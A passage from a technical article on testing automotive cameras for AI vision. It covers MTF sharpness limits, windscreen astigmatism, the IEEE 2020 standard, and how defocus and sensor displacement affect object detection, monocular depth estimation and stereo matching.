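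Training probably explains much of the contrast between the two studies. *SS-SFR* trained each detector separately on every level of blur, so its test has the same limitation as the General Motors aperture study. Faster R-CNN's score for small objects also rose from 51.3 to 56.1 at the strongest blur, which suggests that chance differences between training runs were larger than the effect of blur.

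The sharpness readings in *SS-SFR* seem too high under heavy blur. MTF50 was 0.120 with two pixels of added blur and 0.119 with three, but the Gaussian formula, allowing for the softness of the original pictures, gives about 0.09 and 0.06. The measured value seems to have stopped falling, perhaps because the software selects small regions around each edge and cuts off a wide blur. If so, true sharpness fell by about three quarters, and "roughly half" understates the loss.

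*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) also retrained its detectors, but found a clearer loss. It tested ship detection in satellite pictures at eight levels of contrast at the Nyquist frequency, from 25% down to 0.5%. Over that range, the detector YOLOv5s's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 41.2 to 32.7 in pictures where one pixel covers a metre. The decline was uneven, with a better result at 1% contrast than at 1.5%, but some of this may be chance because each setting had only one training run. Doubling the ground distance covered by each pixel lowered the detector's score by 6.7 points on average, nearly as much as the whole range of blur did. The largest losses came when severe blur and severe noise occurred together, and an MTF limit does not account for noise.

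The most relevant result for production testing comes from Müller and Braun (2023). In *MTF as a performance indicator for AI algorithms?*, they ran detection and segmentation algorithms on pictures of varying optical quality. Strong aberrations clearly reduced performance. But MTF did not correlate satisfactorily with performance when the differences were as small as those between cameras from one production line, and they question judging finished cameras by fixed MTF thresholds.

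This is compatible with the correlation of 0.86 between MTF50 and classifier accuracy in LensCorruptions. The 100 lenses in that test ranged from poor to excellent, which makes any real trend easy to see. Among lenses of similar quality, the trend is small compared with everything else that affects a detector. Koren (2023), in *Image Information Metrics In Imatest*, cites work by Liu and colleagues in which cameras with the same MTF50 differed reliably in detection performance, while changes in lighting had far larger effects.

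### When a blurrier camera gets a better reading

A reading at one level of detail can also mislead when blur is strong. For an even disc c pixels wide, the contrast at ν cycles per pixel is

M = 2·J₁(πcν)/(πcν)

where J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave that dies away slowly. M first reaches zero when c·ν = 1.22. At that point the disc is 1.22 times as wide as one bright and one dark stripe together, and it collects the same mixture of light wherever it lies. With a slightly wider disc, a point in the middle of a bright stripe collects so much light from the two dark neighbours that it comes out darker than average, which produces the reversed stripes described in the first section. The slanted-edge method reports only the size of M, so the reversal looks like recovered contrast.

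Contrast at half the Nyquist frequency falls to zero when the blur disc is 4.9 pixels wide. The table compares the contrast at this frequency with the average over all frequencies up to Nyquist, ignoring contrast reversals.

| Blur disc | Contrast at half-Nyquist | Average contrast up to Nyquist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 92% | 90% |
| 2 pixels | 72% | 68% |
| 3 pixels | 45% | 48% |
| 4 pixels | 18% | 39% |
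| 5 pixels | 2%, reversed | 32% |
| 6 pixels | 12%, reversed | 27% |
| 7 pixels | 12%, reversed | 24% |

A contrast reading of 12% at half the Nyquist frequency could come from a blur disc 4.3, 6 or 7 pixels wide, and a camera with seven pixels of blur scores better on this measure than one with five. The average contrast across spatial frequencies, however, falls steadily as the disc widens.

In a December 2024 study, Wolf and colleagues tested whether this matters for segmentation. They simulated 1,331 combinations of defocus and astigmatism on pictures from A2D2, a driving dataset recorded without a windscreen. They compared the MTF at half-Nyquist, the Strehl ratio and the optical informative gain. The Strehl ratio is the area under the MTF curve divided by the area for a perfect lens limited only by diffraction. The optical informative gain is the same ratio calculated from the squared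 MTF, which gives more weight to detail that keeps its contrast.

The correlation with mIoU was 0.54 for half-Nyquist MTF and 0.75 for each of the other two. These are Chatterjee correlations, which are near 0 when a reading gives no information about performance and near 1 when it determines performance, even if the relationship is nonlinear. They aren't comparable with ordinary correlations such as the 0.86 above. Half-Nyquist MTF followed mIoU well under mild aberration. The results scattered widely under strong aberration because the MTF no longer fell steadily with finer detail, so a single point on the MTF curve no longer reflected the area beneath it. Wolf and colleagues think a half-Nyquist requirement isn't valid for car optics because their aberrations are typically too strong.

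That conclusion depends on the camera. The simulations extended to a full wavelength of defocus, which at f/1.6 with 2.1 µm pixels means a disc at least six pixels wide. Telephoto cameras behind windscreens may reach that range, but a camera that keeps distant objects within two pixels of blur has much less defocus. For a pure disc, the reversed contrast never exceeds 13%, so a limit of 40% would still reject every camera past the first zero. The reading can still mislead if it is used to rank poor cameras or if the limit is very low.

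MTF50 avoids the reversal, at least for a disc-shaped blur, because the contrast crosses 50% only once. But two cameras with the same MTF50 can differ elsewhere on the curve, which MTF50 doesn't measure. Calculating the area under the curve requires no extra photograph, because the slanted-edge photograph already provides the whole curve.

The same study found that mIoU was highest at the average blur of the training pictures and slightly lower with perfect optics. A camera sharper than those used for training is also a mismatch. To correct this, Wolf and colleagues propose including each level of aberration in the training pictures as often as it occurs in manufactured parts.

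### Testing windscreens

Glassmakers have traditionally judged windscreens by refractive power, the focusing strength of the glass in dioptres. It depends on how strongly the glass curves the light wave, and the industry specifies it only in the horizontal and vertical directions. Wolf and colleagues show mathematically that measurements in these two directions miss oblique astigmatism, in which the error in the wave has the shape of a saddle turned by 45°. This error curves along the diagonals but is straight along the horizontal and vertical axes, so the measured refractive power is zero and a windscreen that blurs diagonal detail can pass.

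An MTF limit for the windscreen alone could reject good windscreen-camera pairs and pass bad ones, because the focus errors of the glass and the camera can add up or cancel. Measuring every finished pair would avoid this, but the car maker would have to decide what to do with pairs that fail, and fitting the glass into the car body changes its shape again.

Wolf and colleagues suggest measuring the complete wave error of sample windscreens in a laboratory, simulating how that error and camera tolerances together affect the vision model, and then finding a simpler measurement that captures the errors that matter to the model. In their 2023 sensitivity study, defocus affected segmentation more than either kind of astigmatism did, so a simpler measurement should at least measure defocus accurately. Their complaint is that nobody knows how good windscreens need to be, not that windscreens are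 generally too poor.

### What the automotive standard requires

The current standard is IEEE 2020-2024, developed under the project name P2020 and published by the engineering association IEEE in March 2025. IEEE (2025) describes it as a set of objective test methods, with information to help companies compare results. Imatest's *IEEE 2020* lists seven groups of indicators: flare, geometric calibration, noise, dynamic range, spatial frequency response (the slanted-edge result), flicker and contrast performance. According to Image Engineering's *IEEE-2020 Standard Testing*, the contrast group includes a contrast signal-to-noise ratio, which addresses the noise that an MTF ignores.

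According to the working group's page at the IEEE Standards Association, the standard is meant to specify methods and metrics and to create reference points across the industry. Its stated scope doesn't include a minimum sharpness for pedestrian detection or any other vision task. Compliance therefore shows how a company measured its camera, but the company still has to choose the limit. IEEE has authorised a further P2020 project whose scope includes the effects of fitting a camera into a vehicle, which should be relevant to windscreens.

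### Setting the limit

The MTF is still worth keeping as a factory test. It's cheap, and suppliers already know how to measure it. It also doesn't depend on the vision model, which may change several times during a camera's life. What a manufacturer needs is a limit derived from the task:

1. State what the system must find, at what distance, in which part of the picture and with what recall.
2. Run the unchanged model on simulated pictures at a range of sensor displacements, as in the previous section. *Realistic Image Degradation with Measured PSF* (2018) proposes this for finding how much thermal defocus a driver-assistance algorithm can tolerate.
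3. Put a slanted edge through the same simulation. For each object size and region of the picture, record the reading at the point where recall drops below the requirement.
4. Tighten the limit to allow for heat, ageing and measurement error.
5. Build real cameras just above and just below the limit, and count how many the test classifies wrongly.

Object size affects both the limit and the best level of detail for the test. Suppose the second step shows that a detector tolerates blur up to an eighth of a pedestrian's width. With the 6 mm camera from earlier sections, a pedestrian is 24 pixels wide at 60 m and 36 pixels wide at 40 m, so the largest tolerable blur discs are 3 and 4.5 pixels across. These leave 45% and 7% contrast at half-Nyquist, and 7% is too close to zero to be a useful limit. A coarser pattern that repeats every eight pixels gives 84% and 66%, which a factory can measure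 more reliably.

The limits should also differ across the picture. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (Jakab, Deegan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a fisheye lens can image a point of light as a compact spot at the centre and a wide, lopsided one at the edge. A limit on average sharpness could pass a camera that is blurred at the edge of the picture, where children appear beside a reversing car. Each region needs its own limit in both directions, and the less sharp direction should decide whether the region passes.

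The allowance for heat can be larger than the permitted manufacturing error. At f/1.6 with 2.1 µm pixels, a three-pixel disc corresponds to a focus displacement of 10 µm. If heat can move the focus by 5 µm, only 5 µm remains for manufacturing error. The disc must then be no wider than 1.5 pixels when the camera leaves the factory, which raises the half-Nyquist limit from 45% to 84% for defocus alone.

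A single sharpness reading doesn't show the direction of the focus error. At the factory, a camera whose sensor is 5 µm too far forward gives the same reading for a distant target as one whose sensor is 5 µm too far back. If heat then moves both sensors back 5 µm, the first camera becomes sharp and the second reaches the full 10 µm of allowed error. A through-focus measurement distinguishes the two cameras, so the manufacturer can set a different limit for each direction.

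## Testing depth estimation from a single camera

Monocular depth estimation uses a single image to predict the distance to the scene at each pixel. Defocus can make a detector miss an object, but a depth model still returns a distance for every pixel, so its user may not notice that blur has made those distances wrong.

A single image doesn't determine distance on its own. A toy car at 1 m and a real one at 15 m can look the same, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training about object sizes, perspective and texture. Researchers usually report some of the following scores:

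- Relative error is the average of |estimated − true| / true distance, so 0.1 means that estimates are off by 10% on average.
- Root-mean-square error (RMSE), usually in metres, gives extra weight to large errors, which mostly occur on distant objects.
- Threshold accuracy is the share of pixels whose estimate is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

### Lost detail and an added cue

Defocus removes some of the detail that depth models use. For example, the gravel in a road surface looks finer with distance, but this gradient disappears where the blur disc is wider than the image of the stones. Blur also widens an object's outline, which makes its border with the background harder to locate.

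Defocus also provides a depth cue, because the width of the blur disc depends on distance. A model may ignore this cue, use it correctly or use it incorrectly. Many photographs show a sharp person in front of a blurred background, and a model trained on them could learn to treat blurred regions as distant. When a camera is focused far away, near objects are blurred instead, so such a model would overestimate the distance to a blurred obstacle 2 m from the car.

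Blurring the whole image with the same blur disc tests only how depth estimation handles the loss of detail. Testing whether it also uses blur as a cue to depth requires blur that changes with distance, as in the near-focus and far-focus images by Kar and colleagues.

### One amount of blur fits two distances

Blur doesn't show which side of the focus distance an object is on. Two objects at distances d₁ and d₂ have equal blur discs when both are equally far from the focus distance s in dioptres:

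1/d₁ − 1/s = 1/s − 1/d₂, or 1/d₁ + 1/d₂ = 2/s

For a camera focused at 2 m, the right-hand side is 1, and the earlier pair of 1.5 m and 3 m satisfies the equation (2/3 + 1/3 = 1). An object at 1.2 m has the same blur as one at 6 m, so choosing the wrong side of the focus distance would give a fivefold error.

The ambiguity disappears if the camera focuses on the nearest or farthest point of the scene, because everything else is then on one side of the focus distance. There is also a dead zone near the focus distance, where the blur is too small to measure.

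Carvalho, Le Saux and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Depth from Defocus*, examined whether a neural network could overcome both problems. They used indoor photographs with known depth and simulated a 15 mm, f/2.8 camera with 5.6 µm pixels. Such a camera has a dead zone, where blur is less than one pixel, from about 1.8 to 2.3 m when focused at 2 m and from about 5 to 18 m when focused at 8 m. They trained and tested a convolutional network on sharp pictures, then on pictures blurred for each focus distance.

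| Pictures | Relative error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.226 | 0.706 m |
| Focus at 2 m | 0.068 | 0.274 m |
| Focus at 4 m | 0.085 | 0.398 m |
| Focus at 8 m | 0.060 | 0.324 m |

The network did well with the focus at 2 m, even though many blur widths then correspond to two distances, and its error didn't rise in the dead zone. It evidently combined blur with the layout of the scene. Two older methods that calculate distance from blur without recognising anything in the scene had relative errors of 0.273 and 0.429, even with the focus at 8 m, a setting at which this ambiguity hardly matters indoors.

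These gains are probably larger than a real camera would give. The simulation calculated the blur from the true depth map, using the same formula for the training and test pictures, so the blur in the test pictures encoded the correct depth in a form the network had already seen. Carvalho and colleagues partly concede this when they call the approach open to dispute. The experiment shows that a network can learn to use blur, but not that a network trained on sharp pictures would benefit from it.

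### Blur from an unfamiliar camera

A model that learns to estimate distance from blur learns a conversion specific to the camera it was trained on. Suppose the model relies on blur alone and was trained with a camera focused at 1 m with an aperture of f/4. Opening the aperture to f/2 doubles the diameter of every blur disc. An object at 1.5 m now has the blur that an object at 3 m had in training, so the model would estimate twice the true distance. An object at 2 m would have the same blur as the horizon did at f/4.

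Wijayasingha and colleagues measured this effect with simulated blur on indoor pictures, at distances of up to 2 m. They trained a network on two strengths of blur and tested it on two others, where the RMSE was 0.193 m and 0.165 m. They then divided the network's blur measurements by a constant that combines each camera's focal length, f-number, focus distance and pixel size. This reduced the RMSE to 0.123 m and 0.117 m without retraining. The constant has to be fairly accurate, because in one test a value 18% too high raised the error by about 16%.

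The correction accounts for blur but not for the size of objects in the picture. When Wijayasingha and colleagues shrank the pictures to 60% of their size, to imitate a shorter focal length with a wider view, the RMSE rose from 0.123 m to 0.438 m. A test that changes the lens therefore has to separate the effect of blur from that of magnification, because a lens can change both, as did the attack lenses that Zhou and colleagues held in front of cameras.

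Focus drift can also make a depth model less accurate on the fixed-focus camera it was trained on. If the sensor of a 6 mm camera focused at 1 m moves 10 µm too far back, the shift adds 0.28 dioptre of focus error, and an object at 2 m has the blur that an object at 4.5 m had before. If the sensor moves 10 µm forwards instead, the object at 2 m has the blur previously seen at 1.3 m. Real models also use other cues, so their errors should be smaller than these distances suggest, but relying on blur can still make them more sensitive to focus drift.

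### Older models under even blur

The broadest comparison of depth models under defocus is *RoboDepth* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which tested 42 models, 32 on the KITTI driving dataset and 10 on indoor scenes. Its 18 kinds of image corruption include defocus, simulated as in ImageNet-C by blurring the whole image with the same uniform disc. Because this blur doesn't vary with distance, it gives the models no correct distance cue.

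They combined relative error and threshold accuracy into a single score, the depth estimation error:

(relative error − threshold accuracy + 1) / 2

A perfect model scores zero. A score of 0.5 means the two measures are equal, for instance when the relative error is 0.4 and only 40% of pixels are within a factor of 1.25. The table gives the score on sharp pictures and the average over all severities of defocus, of which there are five outdoors and four indoors.

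| Model | Scenes | Sharp | Defocus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoViT, high resolution | Driving | 0.094 | 0.145 |
| MonoViT | Driving | 0.099 | 0.180 |
| Lite-Mono Large | Driving | 0.102 | 0.222 |
| MonoDepth2, ResNet-18 | Driving | 0.119 | 0.244 |
| MonoDepth2, ResNet-50 | Driving | 0.117 | 0.427 |
| RA-Depth | Driving | 0.096 | 0.499 |
| DIFFNet | Driving | 0.102 | 0.513 |
| DynaDepth, ResNet-50 | Driving | 0.113 | 0.532 |
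| DepthFormer, larger pre-training set | Indoor | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| DPT | Indoor | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| DepthFormer, smaller pre-training set | Indoor | 0.125 | 0.220 |
| BTS | Indoor | 0.122 | 0.337 |

Accuracy on sharp pictures is a poor predictor of accuracy under defocus. DIFFNet and Lite-Mono Large scored the same on sharp driving pictures, but DIFFNet's error under defocus was more than twice Lite-Mono Large's. A larger network doesn't necessarily help. MonoDepth2 with the 50-layer ResNet was slightly better than the 18-layer version on sharp pictures but much worse on blurred ones.

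Kong and colleagues found that models that use transformers were usually more robust, at different severities and for most kinds of damage. They attribute this to the models' ability to relate distant parts of a picture. This explanation is plausible for defocus, because converging road edges and an object's position on the ground remain visible under blur that removes small details.

Pre-training on ImageNet had mixed effects. Kong and colleagues also trained MonoDepth2 on both video and stereo pairs, though it still estimated depth from a single picture. With pre-training, this version scored 0.116 on sharp pictures and 0.447 under defocus, compared with 0.146 and 0.228 without it. When the model was trained on video alone, pre-training slightly improved its score even under defocus.

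The averages don't indicate how much accuracy a typical car would lose, because even the mildest disc is about six pixels wide in a picture 640 pixels wide. If a camera with 2.1 µm pixels and an f/1.6 lens records a picture 1,920 pixels wide, and software shrinks it to 640, the sensor would have to be displaced by about 60 µm to produce that disc. The ranking is more useful than the size of the errors, but it may change when blur varies with distance.

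### What recent studies gave current models

The models in that comparison are now old. More recent general-purpose models, such as Depth Anything 3, Depth Pro, MoGe-2 and UniDepth V2, can estimate distances in metres in scenes unlike their training pictures. Many use large transformers, which is a reason to expect them to handle blur better than the older convolutional networks did, but testing would be needed to confirm this.

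Three studies from 2026 compare some of these models with methods that use defocus. All three give the single-image models sharp pictures, so the published errors don't measure how defocus affects these models. Even on sharp pictures, though, the models can be inaccurate. On Booster, a dataset of indoor scenes, the version of Depth Anything 3 that predicts depth in metres had a relative error of 0.426, and its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth at only 6% of pixels. The usual cause was scale, since most single-image models recovered a scene's main structure but placed the entire scene too near or too far.

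Blur can help estimate scale because it depends on distance in metres, not on an object's usual size. The three studies supply this information in very different ways.

### Several photographs at different focus distances

*Zero-Shot Depth from Defocus* (Zuo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates depth from a focus stack, a set of photographs taken from one position with different focus distances. As the focus moves from near to far, each patch of the scene becomes sharp and then blurred again. The network compares each patch across the stack, using the known focus distance of each photograph. A patch is sharpest in the photograph whose focus distance is closest to the patch's true distance, which removes the ambiguity.

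ZEDD, a dataset built to test the method, contains 100 real scenes captured with a 50 mm lens and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. For each of the 50 test scenes, the network received five photographs taken at f/2.8, with focus distances between 0.8 and 8.1 m. Its relative error was 0.089. Depth Pro, the best single-image model in the comparison, had an error of 0.201 with one sharp photograph at f/16. UniDepth V2 and MoGe-2 had errors of 0.253 and 0.278.

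Zuo and colleagues state that they don't intend this as a head-to-head comparison. Five photographs with known focus distances contain far more information about scale than one sharp photograph. When they replaced the focus distances with the order of the photographs, the relative error of a smaller version of their network rose from 0.099 to 0.399. Their results show that an adjustable lens makes accurate depth estimation possible in a static scene, but not that blur in a single frame would improve Depth Pro.

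One of their training results also supports the warning about unfamiliar cameras. They normally varied the aperture and the PSF's shape at random during training. When they trained the smaller version with a single aperture and only a Gaussian PSF, its error rose from 0.099 to 0.128.

### One sharp photograph and one blurred photograph

A method by Ueda, Yagawa and colleagues (2026), in *DfD-GS*, needs only two pictures from the same position. One is sharp, and the other is focused on the nearest point of the scene, so that blur increases with distance and the ambiguity disappears. The method also receives the focus distance and the strength of the blur. It works in three steps:

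1. A network compares the two pictures and estimates each pixel's distance from the focus plane in dioptres, with a confidence value.
2. The method multiplies the relative depth map from Depth Anything 3 by a single factor, so that it fits the most reliable of these estimates.
3. Another network corrects local errors.

On Booster, with simulated blur, the method's relative error was 0.075, compared with 0.230 for UniDepth V2 given only the sharp picture. On WildRGB-D, another collection of real scenes, the method had a lower relative error than Depth Anything 3 (0.272 against 0.323) but a higher RMSE than every single-image model. It placed the scenes too close, and the largest errors in metres were in the background. Ueda and colleagues suggest that the short focal length and small sensor used for WildRGB-D produced too little blur.

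They also photographed five real scenes with a 70 mm lens. Their method was more accurate than most single-image models, but Depth Anything 3 had smaller errors in three of the five scenes. The results were therefore less clear with real blur than with simulated blur.

Blur is also hard to measure on surfaces without texture. A classical method in the same study had a relative error of 0.102 on Booster but gave a depth for only 52% of pixels. The type of texture can also cause errors. *Depth from Differential Defocus beyond Geometric Optics* (Luo, 2026) shows that diffraction makes fine detail change less than expected when the focus changes slightly. With a simulated f/6 camera, a conventional two-picture method placed two textures on the same flat print 1.56 cm apart in depth.

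### Blur that a program generates

*Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* (Zhang, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a single sharp photograph. An image generator makes three versions with different strengths of bokeh, the blur in out-of-focus areas, and an added module lets an existing depth model compare them with the original. With this addition, UniDepth V2's relative error on the ETH3D dataset fell from 0.160 to 0.074, still higher than the 0.042 of Metric3D v2, another single-image model.

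The generator adds blur according to what it has learned about scenes, so the extra information comes from its training, not from a lens measurement. The quality of this blur matters a great deal. In a test on driving pictures, the error of Depth Anything V2 fell from 0.097 to 0.084 with the full method, but rose to 0.227 when an ordinary image generator supplied the blurred versions.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the original photograph is sharp, so their results don't show how the method would perform with a defocused camera. Generating the blurred versions takes about 49 seconds per picture, which is too slow for use in a moving vehicle.

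The table shows how different the inputs were. The errors come from different datasets, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Method and dataset | Input | Relative error | Single-image model with one sharp photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, ZEDD | Five photographs and their focus distances | 0.089 | Depth Pro, 0.201 |
| Ueda and colleagues, Booster | One sharp and one blurred picture, blur strength and focus distance | 0.075 | UniDepth V2, 0.230 |
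| Zhang and colleagues, ETH3D | One sharp photograph and three generated versions | 0.074 | UniDepth V2, 0.160 |

### Why the cue weakens outdoors

Blur depends on 1/d, which changes very little at long range. When an object moves from d₁ to d₂ without crossing the focus distance, its blur disc changes by about

(f²/N) · |1/d₁ − 1/d₂|

The next table compares two car cameras with the lens that Zuo and colleagues used.

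| Object moves | 6 mm, f/1.6 | 16 mm, f/1.6 | 50 mm, f/2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 m | 11 µm | 80 µm | 450 µm |
| From 10 to 20 m | 1.1 µm | 8 µm | 45 µm |
| From 50 to 100 m | 0.2 µm | 1.6 µm | 9 µm |

With the 6 mm lens and 2.1 µm pixels, moving an object from 50 to 100 m changes its blur disc by only a tenth of a pixel. Moving the sensor by 10 µm in the same camera changes the blur of a distant object by 6 µm, about 28 times as much. At these distances, blur mostly indicates the state of the focus and contains almost no information about the object's distance.

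A small mistake in measuring blur also causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. Ueda and colleagues calculate that, in their 70 mm photographs, one pixel of blur radius corresponds to about 1.4 cm of depth at 0.3 m. At 3 m, with the same settings, it would correspond to about 1.4 m.

Zuo and colleagues also report weaker defocus outdoors. On DIODE, a dataset with indoor and outdoor scenes, they simulated focus stacks at a wide aperture of f/1.4, and their method had a relative error of 0.160, compared with 0.289 for Depth Pro. But its threshold accuracy was 77.9%, only slightly above the 75.7% that MoGe-2 achieved with a single sharp picture.

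Blur is unlikely to be a useful distance cue for a car camera beyond the first few metres. It is more important to know how much blur damages the cues the model already uses, and whether it shifts the estimates in a consistent direction.

### A test procedure

ZEDD is a good starting point for robots that work at close range. Each scene has 54 photographs, taken at nine focus distances and six apertures, and a dense lidar depth map. A car maker needs similar pictures from its own camera at longer distances, or pictures with blur simulated from depth maps. The model should stay unchanged throughout the test, and if the product deblurs pictures before estimating depth, the test should include that step.

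Current models can make large errors in scale on sharp pictures, so the test has to measure how much a model's depth estimates change between a sharp reference and a blurred picture of the same scene. Even at f/16, a 50 mm lens focused at 3.1 m blurs a point at 1 m into a disc about 0.1 mm wide, roughly a dozen pixels in ZEDD's full-size pictures. A photograph focused nearer is therefore a better reference for near objects.

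**Changing the focus distance with the aperture fixed** changes which objects are sharp and which are nearer or farther than the focus distance. With the focus at 2 m, the tester can compare objects at 1.5 m and 3 m, which have the same blur. If the model places both too far away, it probably treats blur as a sign of distance. Changing focus also changes the field of view slightly, so Zuo and colleagues warp every photograph to match the view at one focus distance. Without this correction, a change in magnification could be mistaken for an effect of blur.

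**Changing the aperture with the focus distance fixed** makes all the blur discs larger or smaller but leaves each object on the same side of focus. Opening the aperture from f/5.6 to f/1.4 admits 16 times as much light, so the tester should shorten the exposure time and keep the gain fixed to prevent noise from changing along with blur.

The test can include a copy of the sharp picture blurred with the same disc everywhere, which removes detail without adding a correct distance cue. If a model does worse with real defocus than with this even blur at a similar width on the same object, it may be using the differences in blur incorrectly.

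For a fixed-focus camera, sensor displacement in both directions replaces the change of focus distance.

Testers should score each range of distances separately, because a wall or a stretch of nearby road can supply most of the pixels in an overall average. They should also score object edges separately. A band ten pixels wide around a pedestrian who is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall covers about 6,000 pixels, or 0.3% of a two-megapixel picture. If every estimate in that band were wrong, the average would hardly change, but a robot could misjudge the gap beside the person. Testers can find these bands from sudden jumps in the true depth map, and should separate blurred objects in front of sharp backgrounds from sharp objects in front of blurred backgrounds.

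Relative error and RMSE ignore the direction of each error, so the report should also give the median of estimated distance divided by true distance. A median of 1 means no overall bias, 1.2 means that a typical estimate is 20% too far, and 0.8 means that it is 20% too near. For an obstacle at 20 m, estimates of 15 m and 25 m have the same relative error, but with the 25 m estimate, a car has less time to brake than its software calculates. Computing the median separately for objects in front of and behind the focus distance helps to identify the cause of any bias.

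| Pattern in the results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Errors increase in both directions, with a median ratio near 1 | Loss of detail |
| Blurred objects move farther away on both sides of focus | The model treats blur as a sign of distance |
| The whole scene moves nearer or farther by the same factor | A scale error, possibly from a change in field of view |
| Errors increase mainly at outlines | Blur has mixed the object with its background |

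## Testing depth estimation from two cameras

An object appears at slightly different positions in the images from two cameras mounted side by side, and the difference gives its distance by triangulation. This avoids the guesswork about scale in single-image models. But the software must match the same point in both images, and it needs an exact model of where each camera would image that point. Defocus can interfere with the matching, and a displaced sensor also changes where points appear in the image.

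### How two pictures give a distance

Software first aligns the two pictures so that every point lies on the same row in both. For each patch of the left picture, it then searches that row of the right picture for the patch that looks most similar. This search is stereo matching, and the horizontal shift it finds is the disparity. *UE5-Forest* (2026), a simulated stereo dataset for forestry drones, gives the standard conversion to distance:

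d = f·B/D

Here B is the separation between the cameras, D is the disparity in pixels and f is the focal length, also in pixels. For a 6 mm lens and 2.1 µm pixels, f is 2,857 pixels. With the cameras 12 cm apart, an object at 20 m has a disparity of about 17 pixels. A one-pixel matching error changes the depth estimate by about 1.2 m at that distance. The depth error grows with the square of the distance, so the same matching error changes the estimate by 7 cm at 5 m and about 7 m at 50 m.

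### Equal blur in both pictures

If both cameras are equally out of focus, a point still looks the same in both pictures, but there is less texture to match. For example, if a 20 µm sensor displacement gives distant objects six pixels of blur at f/1.6, texture that repeats every eight pixels keeps about 45% of its contrast. The sensor noise stays the same, so the matching uncertainty it causes roughly doubles. Finer texture may vanish, and a network then has to estimate depth there from the surroundings.

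*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) tested stereo networks on computer-generated video with 20 kinds of image corruption. For defocus, it blurred both pictures with the same disc, 12 pixels wide, at every distance. On the 6 mm example camera, this much blur would take a displacement of about 40 µm. The table shows how many pixels' disparity estimates changed by more than one pixel when the blur was added. The last column gives the share of pixels whose estimates were already wrong by more than one pixel on sharp pictures.

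| Network | Training data | Changed by blur | Wrong when sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACVNet | Scene Flow | 8.1% | 14.8% |
| LEAStereo | Scene Flow | 8.6% | 19.9% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Scene Flow | 10.6% | 15.3% |
| GANet | Scene Flow | 12.3% | 23.2% |
| LEAStereo | KITTI | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| GANet | KITTI | 41.3% | 27.9% |

Training data mattered more than the choice of network. LEAStereo and GANet were both more than three times as sensitive to blur after training on KITTI's street scenes as after training on Scene Flow, a computer-generated dataset. The test pictures were also computer-generated, so the KITTI-trained versions may have done badly partly because the scenes were unfamiliar, and the order could be different on real roads.

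These figures measure stability, not accuracy. Oei and colleagues compare each network's result on a blurred picture with its result on the sharp one, and point out that a network with a constant output would score perfectly. A disparity that changes under blur could even be closer to the true value. They found much larger errors under noise than under defocus, though the comparison depends on how strong they made each.

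*DispBench* (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) measured errors against the true disparity instead, applying the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions identically to both pictures. On KITTI, the transformer-based network STTR was less robust than the older convolutional GWCNet under every corruption, including defocus. Results on computer-generated scenes did not predict those on KITTI, so the paper concludes that driving simulators can't replace real pictures in such tests. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the two networks it could compare on KITTI, but the mismatch is a good reason to include real pictures.

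### Unequal blur

When only one camera is out of focus, the same object looks different in the two images. A sharp kerb in the left image must be matched to a blurred one in the right, and a patch from elsewhere on the same row may look more similar.

Blur can also cause false matches on fine repeating texture. A blur disc six pixels wide reverses the contrast of stripes that repeat every four pixels. The match stays correct if both pictures are blurred, because the stripes reverse in both. If only one is blurred, the best match is off by half a repeat, or two pixels, which would change the estimated distance of an object at 20 m to about 18 or 23 m. This error should be occasional, because real surfaces mix coarse and fine texture and the reversed stripes are faint.

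The camera with the displaced sensor isn't always the blurrier one. The table compares a 6 mm camera correctly focused on very distant objects with one whose sensor is 20 µm too far back, both at f/1.6.

| Object distance | Correctly focused camera | Camera with displaced sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 5.4 pixels | 0.6 pixels |
| 3.6 m | 3.0 pixels | 3.0 pixels |
| 5 m | 2.1 pixels | 3.8 pixels |
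| 20 m | 0.5 pixels | 5.4 pixels |
| 100 m | 0.1 pixels | 5.8 pixels |

At 3.6 m the two blur discs are the same size, even though one camera is focused beyond the object and the other in front of it. A workshop test with a target at about that distance would miss the fault, because the images from both cameras would be equally sharp.

According to *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (2024), most stereo methods assume cameras with identical properties, although differences are common in practice. The work it describes on unequal pairs mostly deals with images of different resolution. Some of those ideas might carry over to defocus, such as reducing the better image to the quality of the worse one before matching, or comparing learned features instead of raw brightness.

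Neither 2025 benchmark blurs only one picture in a pair, varies the blur with distance, or moves a real sensor. It is therefore still unknown how much accuracy a current stereo network loses when one camera drifts out of focus, and a manufacturer would have to measure the loss.

### A displaced sensor also changes the scale

As in the detection tests, moving a sensor back enlarges its image, because the light heading for different parts of the image is still spreading apart when it reaches the sensor. For a thin 6 mm lens, a shift of 20 µm enlarges the image by 20/6,000, or about 0.33%, and moves a point that is 500 pixels from the centre about 1.7 pixels further out.

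If both sensors move back together, every disparity grows by 0.33% and an object at 20 m appears 7 cm too close, which hardly matters. If only the left one moves, the disparity changes by the full 1.7 pixels at 500 pixels from the centre. There, a flat wall 20 m away seems to be at 18.2 m on the right of the picture and at 22.2 m on the left. The distance in the middle is correct, so the wall appears to be turned at an angle even though the matching has worked perfectly. Points above and below the centre also shift vertically, so their matches may no longer lie on the row that the software searches.

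This error can be serious even when each camera passes its sharpness test. The earlier limit of two pixels of blur for distant objects allowed a displacement of 6.7 µm. In one camera of a stereo pair, that displacement shifts a point 500 pixels from the centre by 0.56 pixels, which changes a 20 m depth estimate by about 65 cm. Calibration after assembly removes any scale difference present at that time, but not one that develops later.

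All these figures assume a thin lens, with each cone of light centred on a ray that passes straight through the middle of the lens. In a real camera lens, the central ray may meet the sensor at an angle closer to perpendicular, which makes the change of scale smaller. In some lenses the ray is almost perpendicular to the sensor, so the scale stays nearly constant. The manufacturer has to measure the effect for its own lens.

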